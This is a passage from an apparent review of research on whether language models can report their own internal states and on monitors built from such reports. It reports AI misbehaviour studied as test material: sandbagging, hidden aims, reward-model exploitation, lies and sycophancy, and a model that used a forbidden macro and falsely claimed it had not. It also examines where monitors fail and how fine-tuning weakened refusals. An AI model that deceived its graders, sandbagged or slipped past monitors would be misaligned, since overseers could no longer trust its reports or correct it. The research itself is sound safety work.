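| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 9 billion parameters. The naming scores are more impressive than those of untrained models, whose wrong guesses were often "apple". The vector was present at only one token, so it could not keep pushing the model towards the concept's name during its reply.

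Detection rises sharply with the strength of the injection. Gemma 2 9B detected nothing at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted a threshold of this kind by treating ordinary variation in activations as a bell curve. How easily an ideal detector can spot a vector v at strength α then depends on one quantity:

signal = α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ describes how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt, so the square root measures the size of v in units of that variation. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the detector catches about 9% of injections when the signal is 1. Doubling the injection strength raises the signal to 2 and the detection rate to 37%, and doubling it again raises them to 4 and 95%.

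The ideal detector in this calculation is a probe, which computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. Fine-tuning seems to build something similar into the model, except that it outputs a sentence. In Gemma 2 9B, the changes that different concept vectors cause initially point in different directions, then gradually turn towards a shared one. Their average cosine similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer.

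If the model has learned something like a probe, it should detect vectors that resemble those in its training and miss others. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this on Gemma with vectors from other methods, all rescaled to the same length. Gemma detected 91% of the vectors from logistic regression, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors, and 64% of those from ridge regression, which had a similarity of 0.70. Detection rates were between 1% and 9% for three methods with similarities below 0.3, and 0% for random directions. The correlation between similarity and detection was above 0.9, but no method had a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so nobody knows where in that range detection starts to fail.

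Many large disturbances went unreported, which rules out the simplest version of the objection that models only detect anomalies. These misses are also a problem for monitoring, because someone tampering with the model could choose a method whose vectors the model had not learned to detect.

The text around the question also affected the answer. Gemma still reported the right concept in 89% of trials when the prompt named the wrong one, but in only 70% when the system prompt stated a different topic. The failures in the latter case were denials.

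### What zero false alarms can show

All seven models had a false-positive rate of 0.0%. To see what such a result allows, suppose a model raises a false alarm with probability p on each clean control. If the controls are independent, the chance of no alarms in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n (the 3/n rule). Lindsey's Claude models raised no alarms in 100 controls, which is compatible with a true rate of 3%, because a model with that rate would still raise no alarms in 100 controls about 5% of the time.

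Fonseca Rivera and Africa list 125 clean controls, so the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 2.4% by the 3/n rule. Gemma was wrong in three of 50 trials (6%) on random vectors. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to that result because it requires zero alarms, but the exact calculation behind the rule gives an upper limit of about 15%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take around 3,000 controls without an alarm.

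The rule also requires each control to be a fresh test, and these probably weren't. Holding out concepts from training doesn't make the clean runs new, because they contain no planted concept. The main test question also appeared in the training data, so a clean test run largely repeated a prompt that the model had already learned to answer with "no". Running it 125 times gives some evidence of how random the model's replies are, but very little of how often it would raise a false alarm in other conversations.

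Other results in the same paper suggest that the false-positive rate of zero is unreliable. In a test of where to add the vector, Gemma's false-positive rate was 6% for the first token of the prompt, 4% for a middle token and 5% for the last, even though the last-token test used the same layer and position as the main experiment. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested with injections a quarter of the way through the layers, the rate was 100%.

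### Asking which sentence was perturbed

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided yes-or-no questions because they found that small models' answers to them were worthless. They measured how much an injection raised Llama-3.1-8B's raw score for "Yes" relative to "No", both for a question about an injected thought and for control questions like Lindsey's, to which the answer is plainly no. The injection made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost the same size, with an average difference of −0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.033.

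An appendix to the paper instead presents the same numbers as evidence that the "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection. That can't be right, because if answers to the control question shift along with answers to the real one, the shift is not specific to injected thoughts.

Their alternative resembles the labelled-word task of Zou and colleagues. The model reads ten numbered sentences, the software adds a concept vector to the tokens of one of them, and the model has to give that sentence's number. Making the model more likely to say "yes" doesn't favour any number. The software adds the vector to each of the ten sentences in turn, so a model that always answers "1" scores exactly 10%. In a second task, the software adds the vector to two sentences at different strengths and the model has to pick the stronger injection, so guessing gives 50%.

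Before any training, at each model's best layer and strength, Llama-3B picked the right sentence out of five about 65% of the time and Llama-8B about 88%. Llama-1B did no better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results inflates the scores, but not by enough to explain how far the two larger models were above chance.

Introspection Fine-Tuning trains a model on the sentence task. Each example uses a randomly chosen sentence, concept and strength and, in the most successful version, a randomly chosen layer. The penalty is the same as in fitting a probe, applied to the probability that the model gives to the right number. Training used 950 concepts, with 50 held out. The table gives accuracy with ten sentences, averaged over all tested layers and strengths.

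| Model | Right sentence, before | After | Stronger injection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest model, Llama-1B, gained the most and ended up far ahead of the largest. One possible reason is that training used random layers from only the first 16. Llama-1B has just 16 layers, but the larger models have about twice as many, and the test covered their full depth.

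Hahami and colleagues present the second task, which the models never practised, as evidence that the training teaches a general skill. But the trained models in the table still scored below 50% on average. Llama-1B scored 52.2% after another version of the training, in which it also had to name the concept. The trained models succeeded at some combinations of layer and strength, but on average they mostly improved from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

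The sentence task also doesn't measure false alarms. Every trial contains an injection, so there are no clean controls to use in the 3/n rule, and in training the model's reply already begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought." Zou and colleagues did include clean runs in their similar task, and false alarms were common.

Finding the altered sentence may not require much insight into the model's own workings either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues trained a linear probe at several stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B to pick the altered sentence out of nine, using the activation just before the model answered. Very early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

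The probe worked even on a network with random weights, scoring 37.2% compared with 11.3% for a probe with shuffled labels. Attention copies traces of earlier tokens into later ones even when the weights are random. A model that learns the sentence task therefore has to learn to report an easily available signal, and may not learn to read other states. Rubin and colleagues add that the model may not use the same signal as the probe. Their result limits what success at the task can prove, but doesn't show how the model does the task.

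### Whether training reveals an ability or creates one

Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their tests because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The best evidence that training can reveal a general capacity is an experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that changed very little in the model. Macar and colleagues trained one fixed vector and added it to the output of a feed-forward block in Gemma 3 27B on every run. They used 400 concepts and planted a concept in half of the runs.

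On 100 held-out concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the share of trials in which the model both detected and correctly named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. The vector is the same on every run, so it can't carry information about whether a concept is present. The model must therefore already have had most of the mechanism needed for detection. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more likely to report what it detects.

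The steering-awareness models fall between the two accounts, because fine-tuning appears to have redirected an existing process. Even with the added weights switched off, Gemma 2 9B transformed injected vectors in a regular way between the injection layer and the last layer, but the result pointed in a direction that did not trigger a report.

Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report the activation of a single neuron, one unit of a feed-forward block, at a given token. On new text, the reports followed the true values closely. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran, the reports for neurons in later layers showed almost no relation to the new values, except near the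 end of the text. If a neuron's value would normally have been 0.4 and the researchers set it to 3, the model might still report something near 0.4. It had learned to infer from other cues what the neuron's value would normally be, which the researchers call causal bypass.

Their remedy was to overwrite the neuron during training too:

loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on overwritten values + β × penalty for drifting from the original model

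The weight w sets the balance between the two kinds of error. When training included both, the reports followed overwritten values much better and natural values at least as well. The gain on natural values was largest on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali web pages. The skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers left out of training.

This result offers some hope that practice on planted states will help with states that arise on their own, but it concerns single neurons whose natural values the researchers could measure and include in the training. Tang and colleagues count a model as reading its own signal only if it does well on both natural and overwritten values. On their account, a model that succeeds only on overwritten values is detecting anomalies. The steering-awareness models and those trained with Introspection Fine-Tuning were tested only on planted states.

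### Detection without resistance

Detection training made all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested easier to steer, although one might expect a model that notices an injected vector to be harder to steer. They used 150 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. For each question, they made a vector for one particular wrong answer and counted how often the model gave that answer. Averaged over six injection strengths, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B, the largest increase, and from 24.2% to 28.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest.

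Part of this increase comes from how the test counts answers. Strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and the test counts an incoherent reply as a failure to steer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer that the vector promoted. So the original models were not really resisting the steering, but the trained models clearly did not use their detection ability to resist it either.

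The results on harmful requests are more worrying. Without steering, the original Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 such requests and the trained version with 23%. Steering with a vector that promotes compliance, at the highest strength, raised these rates to 19% and 55%. Most of the gap existed before steering, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself weakened refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also do this, so learning to detect planted concepts may not be the cause. Testing this would require another model with the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated examples.

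The training damaged other abilities as well, though less in the Qwen models than in Gemma. Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the added weights down to 70% raised the score to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%.

A model can detect an injected vector without resisting it because it was trained only to report the injection, not to cancel the vector's effect on its other answers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite an injection, but it is unknown whether such models would still detect injections well.

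Some models recover from steering without such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and steered them by adding a vector for an unrelated concept at every token of the reply. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered with a vector for body positions while explaining how to calculate probabilities. It began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a reasonable explanation.

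Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. By the 3/n rule, the true rate on such prompts is probably below 0.04%, although the trials used only 38 different prompts.

These recoveries depend mostly on the text, although they look like a model noticing its own internal state. An unsteered Llama given the off-topic opening of a steered reply restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. The unsteered model's corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, against about 50% under steering. A model can evidently catch the mistake by reading what it has just written, and an overseer with the transcript could do the same.

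It is harder to explain why the model stays mostly on topic after the restart, although the vector is still active. To see whether the text alone could account for this, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance scores of three kinds of steered continuation. Continuations with no opening text averaged 8.7, those that followed an on-topic opening written without steering averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the vector, or from the wording of the correction keeping the model on the question better than an ordinary opening does.

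Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The training examples contained the text of corrections without any active steering, so the model was not trained to answer well while a vector was steering it.

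## From planted secrets to states that arise on their own

When Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested for injected concepts, they knew which concept they had added, at which token and at what strength. An overseer knows none of this about a state that arises on its own. The secrets and habits that researchers train into a model's weights fall between these extremes.

| | Vector added during a run | Secret or habit trained into the weights | State that arises unprompted |
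|---|---|---|---|
| Label | known for every token | known for the model as a whole | none |
| Time of onset | known | unknown | unknown |
| Signal | as strong as the experimenter likes | unknown strength, plus any constant trace of the fine-tuning | unknown strength, mixed with everything else the model computes |
| Comparison | the same text without the vector | the model before fine-tuning | nothing that certainly lacks the state |

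Losing the label matters most, because nobody can count a read-out's errors without one. If we also don't know when the state began, we can't tell whether a read-out that finds nothing failed to detect the state or was applied to the wrong token. An injected vector can also be much stronger than the same concept when it arises on its own, so a read-out that detects the vector might miss the concept in ordinary use.

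### Changes during a run

A concept vector is relatively easy for a model to report because it stands for a word and pushes the model towards saying it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) made changes that don't correspond to a word, such as scaling activations or adding noise to them, while models worked on ordinary benchmark questions. Ferrara asked eight open-weight models whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing was changed. No model did better than chance, and the AUROC over the largest set of trials was 0.5007.

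A linear probe on the same activations did much better. In the two models where Ferrara trained one, it distinguished altered runs from sham runs with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%, and on later layers it made no errors on held-out runs. After fine-tuning on 400 directions, Qwen2.5-7B correctly classified 100 altered runs with new directions and 100 sham runs. The activations therefore contained the information, but the models' answers did not reflect it without fine-tuning.

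The evidence is limited despite the number of trials. The largest set of trials covered only two models, and the comparison across all eight used two questions from each benchmark. One of those two models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every run that Ferrara could score, so the AUROC of its answers is 0.5 whatever its activations contain. Its stated confidence was lower in altered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had similarly found a signal in the probability of "yes", although the answers were almost always "no".

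Ferrara had caused every change and so had labels for training the probe. The probe's success is evidence only about planted states, even though the tasks were ordinary.

### Habits in the weights

Suppose researchers train a model to introduce errors whenever a user asks it to fix spelling. They know the habit exists, but not at which tokens the model represents it, or whether the model represents it at all before acting. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) train the model to describe its habits, so they don't need to find the right activation.

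For their main experiments, they fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one introspection adapter, a small set of added weights, to work on all the copies. At each step, the software attaches the adapter to several copies, prompts each with a general question about any unusual characteristics, and adjusts only the adapter's weights to make the true description of each copy's behaviour more probable. Because the correct description differs between copies, the adapter has to use whatever distinguishes them and can't succeed by learning one answer.

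A second stage discourages invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues collected the adapter's reports on copies they had held back, and a language model scored each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least 2 points lower.

AuditBench, a benchmark from Sheshadri and colleagues, is a harder test. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and covert loyalty to a country. Its developers instilled the behaviours in different ways and then trained the models not to confess to them. A language-model agent investigates each model using an auditing tool and submits ten guesses. With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads the model's internals.

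The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once on 50 of the 56 models. But neither this figure nor the 59% is reduced by false reports. The agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and a model counts among the 50 if the adapter gives one correct report, even among many false ones.

False reports are the adapter's main weakness. It tends to report behaviours from its training set even in models that lack them, especially the original Llama. Shenoy and colleagues also tried a version of it on two models from an exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A team there had trained the models to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, and ten other methods had failed to identify them reliably. Some form of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of the adapter's reports on these two models, but also in 15.8% of its reports on AuditBench models that did not sandbag.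 There was no harmless fine-tuned model for comparison. The details were also mostly wrong. Many reports described a model that fails on some topic unless the user gives a password, which is how the sandbagging examples in the adapter's training set worked.

The adapter may also report habits but miss their purpose. One Llama model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Across 100 questions, the adapter reported 16 of 52 such habits, while the model without the adapter reported only 2. The adapter never reported that the model was trying to get high scores from a reward model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found nearly the opposite on a Claude model with the same hidden aim. Agents that read its activations through an NLA could identify the aim without the training data, but did not find significantly more of the individual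 habits.

### Secret words

Researchers test activation oracles in a similar way. They fine-tune a model to hint at a word without ever writing it, then ask an oracle to name the word from the model's activations. Every answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can also measure whether an oracle's confidence predicts whether it is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to measure confidence on four oracles, with 20 secret words and 6,000 cases per oracle.

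The best method requires a list of possible answers. The software computes the probability the oracle gives each candidate word and divides it by the total for all candidates, instead of letting the oracle write an answer. Suppose an oracle gives "moon" a probability of 10%, the other 19 candidates 5% between them, and "secret", which is not on the list, 50%. If the oracle wrote freely, it would probably answer "secret", which is useless. With the list, "moon" scores 0.10 / 0.15, or 67%. Across the four oracles, this method raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%, where guessing would give 5%. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96.

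Confidence is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With the list, confidence and accuracy differed by 8 to 13 percentage points on average. Without it, the most reliable measure of confidence was how often the oracle gave the same answer in 20 attempts. Tuning the randomness of those attempts required five secret words with known answers. Asking the oracle to write its confidence as a number did not work at all, and one oracle wrote 100 almost every time.

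An auditor looking for an unknown aim has no list of candidates and no known answers. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case. Agreement between attempts still ranks the answers, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89 at the default randomness, so the auditor can check the most consistent answers first. But the auditor can't tell how likely an answer is to be correct at a given level of agreement.

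An oracle's own activations can also contain the secret even when its answers don't name it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. In the clearest setting, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word in 94% of cases, oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it in 71%, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it in 35%.

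A linear probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, and switching off the oracle's added weights in layers 18 to 23 made the oracle more likely to name it. Plausibly, a trace of the word was present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so the oracle could learn to ignore it without doing worse in training. If so, training an oracle on the model under audit could teach it to ignore an aim that the model always has. But the experiment used one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

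### Ratings of mood

When nobody has planted a state, researchers need to find something to compare a reading with. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares a model's ratings of its own mood with probe scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning, and Llama-3.2-3B replied. After each turn, the researchers asked Llama to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question separately, so Llama never saw its earlier ratings. The probe scores came from activations recorded before the question.

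The ratings that Llama wrote hardly varied, and for some moods it gave almost the same number every time. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities behind the answer:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, it writes 7, but its rating by this formula is 7.4. If the probabilities change to 52% and 48%, it still writes 7, while the rating rises to 7.48.

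These ratings tended to rise and fall with the probe scores. The rank correlation ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest, and the probe scores accounted for 12% to 54% of the variation in the ratings. When the researchers steered the model along a probe's direction, the matching rating changed as expected, so the rating depends at least partly on what the probe measures.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were more extreme. Probe scores accounted for 90% of the variation in its ratings of happiness and 93% for interest, but less than 1% for focus and impulsivity. Steering the model towards the probe's "impulsive" end even lowered its rating of its own impulsivity. So a good result for one mood doesn't guarantee a good result for another, even in the same model.

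Martorell and Bianchi trained the probes on replies that the model wrote under opposing system prompts, such as one for happy and one for sad. They therefore checked the ratings of states that arose on their own against probes trained on planted states. Agreement shows that the ratings and the probes share information, but both could be wrong about the mood. Some of the agreement could also come from the conversation itself, because a cheerful exchange might raise both scores, and anyone reading the transcript would notice the cheerfulness too.

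### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so developers want to detect suspicions it doesn't voice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for these in Claude Opus 4.6, partly during Anthropic's audit before the model's release. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so without mentioning a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

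To measure how common this was, the researchers had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. They then used a language model to judge whether each description indicated awareness of a test, and flagged the transcript if at least one was judged to do so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged. Opus 4.6 never voiced a suspicion on 7 of those 10.

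The researchers based the 5% threshold on transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, where the method flagged 2 of 50, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so these false alarms are at least understandable. But 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Flagging a transcript on the strength of one description also magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly detected suspicion at one token in 1,000, and these errors were independent, the share of transcripts it flagged by mistake would be:

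1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A result only slightly above 5% is therefore weak evidence of suspicion.

The method can also miss suspicion that is there. On the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it might be in a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a reply of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

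### Corroboration without a label

Nobody can look up what Opus 4.6 believed. Researchers can, however, change something that should strengthen or weaken the belief and check whether the reading follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use. The NLA indicated suspicion more often on the evaluations.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it. The readings fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.
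- They steered the model with a vector for being tested. The readings rose on all six evaluations they tried and fell when they steered in the opposite direction.

A decoder that only recognised exam questions could pass the comparison with real use and the rewriting test, since both change the text. Steering keeps the prompt the same, but the vector came from a prompt that told the model it was being tested, so the result shows that the NLA can detect a planted suspicion. A decoder that could recognise exam questions and read planted suspicions would pass all three checks without detecting any belief the model had formed on its own. It seems more likely that Opus 4.6 does represent many evaluations as evaluations, but the checks don't prove it.

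A reading is more convincing when it leads to a discovery outside the activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some of the training data paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. Nobody had intended to train this habit into the model, so this is a rare case where independent evidence confirmed a reading of an unplanted state.

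A second read-out can also support the first, especially if it works differently. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. An overseer who searched the descriptions for "deception" could have concluded that the model had planned it.

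### The inference, premise by premise

The following premises must all be true to justify inferring that a read-out that decodes planted states will also detect dangerous states that arise on their own. If any of them is false, a monitor that scores very well on planted states may still miss a dangerous state that arises on its own.

1. The read-out detects planted states that were not in its training data. There is good evidence for this. Oracles name secret words from models they were not trained on, and the introspection adapter found many of AuditBench's hidden behaviours.

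2. It responds to the state and not to a side effect of planting it. The evidence is mixed. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes on the secret-keeping models identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But the probes' training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word.

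3. A state that arises on its own resembles the planted version closely enough. There is little direct evidence, and even changing the method of planting can cause a large drop. An adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B described 64.4% of new behaviours correctly when they were of familiar kinds, but only about 10% of those in AuditBench. They also tested two behaviours that were already in a Llama model before they trained the adapter on it, which is closer to auditing a model as its developer made it. The rate of correct reports was 8–10%, compared with 22–26% when they added the same behaviours afterwards.

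4. The overseer reads the right layer and the right tokens. Researchers who plant a state can use the known answer to choose, but an overseer can't. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers in Qwen3.6-27B, an oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and 6% with activations from halfway. In the Claude model with the hidden aim, an NLA just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, while NLAs two-thirds of the way through did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous work had located the concept there.

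5. The read-out states what it has detected. This is a problem mainly for read-outs that answer in words, and there is evidence against it. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles failed to name words that were still in their activations. The introspection adapter's reports also depend on what its training has led it to expect. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless roles in the training set, correct reports on a group of misaligned AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%.

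6. Dangerous states are as readable as the states that researchers have studied so far. Almost nothing is known about this. The arising states with some support are moods, suspicion of a test and a guess about a user's native language. The closest to a dangerous one comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Told not to use macros in a script, it used one anyway and added a variable that claimed it had not. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the variable was a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone can see the false claim in the script, but the motive is an interpretation based on those descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also caution that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor, and they are unsure whether an NLA would detect it.

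## A separate role that answers questions about the model

An overseer using an activation decoder has to choose which layer and tokens to read, and can miss the relevant state by choosing badly. The observer role in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* removes the need to choose. Conversations with a language model already use special markers to separate the user and assistant roles. The researchers added one role for an overseer's query and another for the observer's answer, and trained the model to answer accurately as the observer.

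The observer and the assistant are the same model, so the observer can attend to activations from every earlier token at every layer. An overseer can insert a query at any point without affecting the rest of the conversation, because the assistant sees neither the query nor the answer. After a user's message, the overseer asks what the assistant will do, and after a reply, what it did.

### Training on predictions and hidden traits

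The researchers added a small set of weights to the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B and trained them. In the first stage, they used supervised fine-tuning on about 45,000 questions with answers, half about predicted behaviour and half about hidden traits.

Each prediction example starts with five sampled replies to a user's prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes questions whose answers should fit at least four of the replies. The observer sees only the prompt. For example, it has to predict the opening phrase of the assistant's reply to a word problem about rowing a boat.

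For the hidden-trait examples, the researchers used a system prompt to give the assistant a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. Haiku wrote a question and answer about the resulting reply, and the researchers then deleted the system prompt, so the observer has to work out from the reply what the assistant was doing. These labels are noisy, and in 15% of the examples the answer quotes words from a different reply to the same prompt.

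The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. Some questions ask which of several descriptions fits the reply that the assistant will give. The wrong options describe replies from four other models to the same prompt, so a general idea of how chatbots reply is not enough. Other questions propose an edit to a conversation and ask how often a certain behaviour would occur afterwards. To find the answer, the researchers sampled ten replies to the edited version and counted. The reward is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

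reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the observer's forecast. If k of the ten replies show the behaviour, y = (k + ½) / 11. Ten replies can't prove that the behaviour always or never happens, so this formula keeps y between about 0.05 and 0.95.

One such question concerned a Spanish phrase that the assistant sometimes mistook for a greeting. After the edit, it made this mistake in 2 of 10 replies, so y = 2.5 / 11, or about 0.23. A forecast of 30% gets a reward of 1 − 0.07², or about 0.995, while a forecast of 90% gets 1 − 0.67², or about 0.55. The observer is therefore rewarded for giving its best estimate of the rate. A reward for yes-or-no accuracy would be the same for forecasts of 60% and 95%.

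Training the observer also changes the assistant, because they share weights. To limit this, the researchers added distillation steps in which the model answers ordinary prompts as the assistant, and training pulls its word probabilities back towards those of the original Qwen. Most benchmark scores changed by no more than a few percentage points. The assistant still drifted from the original, though. On one sample of training prompts, its median reply shrank from 178 words to 140.

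### Five tests on Qwen3.6-27B

The tests mostly use situations that tempt the assistant to mislead or cheat. The experimenters create each situation, then label it by what the assistant does. To test for lies, for example, they put a sentence about building a weapon in front of a chemistry question. If the assistant consistently answers B without that sentence and A with it, they count the A as a lie. They leave out cases where the answers vary too much to classify.

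| Task | What the monitor should detect | Cases | Observer | Honesty training with honesty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | a moral verdict that shifts towards the user's view | 1,500 | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Lies under harm pressure | an answer that changes when the user states a harmful aim | 146 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Reward hacking | a proposed action that games a coding test | 40 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
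| WeirdChat | a false claim to have run code or to be human | 400 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | the direction in which a bet would shift a numerical estimate | 262 | 0.890 | 0.767 |

The scores are AUROCs, computed from the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without any reasoning. The observer averaged 0.907. The best copy of the assistant fine-tuned on general examples of honesty scored 0.864 when questioned directly. GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcript, scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796, and the original assistant 0.776 when asked about its own behaviour.

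The lead over honesty training shrinks when a prompt also asks the honesty-trained model to be honest, which raises its mean to 0.884. The remaining difference comes from the value leakage task. On the other four tasks, both methods average about 0.91. The researchers reasonably left this prompt out of their main comparison because they had not tuned a prompt for any other method, but a developer choosing a monitor would use it.

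The reward-hacking score is uncertain because it was computed from 20 hacks and 20 safe actions, which make 400 pairs. If the observer had ranked a single hack below all the safe actions, it would have gotten 20 pairs wrong, lowering the AUROC by 0.05.

The observer did worse when it reasoned first and then stated a percentage. Its mean was 0.719 before reinforcement learning and 0.823 afterwards, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. Its reasoning grew from an average of 600 tokens to 1,700. The researchers suspect that the answer format explains most of the shortfall, because a stated percentage is coarser than the probabilities behind a one-word answer. Supervised training alone reached 0.904 or 0.907 (the paper gives both figures), so reinforcement learning seems to have added nothing to the best result.

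### Why the outside models did badly

The researchers' main evidence for privileged access comes from two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, which they trained on the same questions and answers about Qwen. If the training data were enough to explain the observer's performance, these models should have done about as well, but their mean AUROCs were only 0.684 and 0.647.

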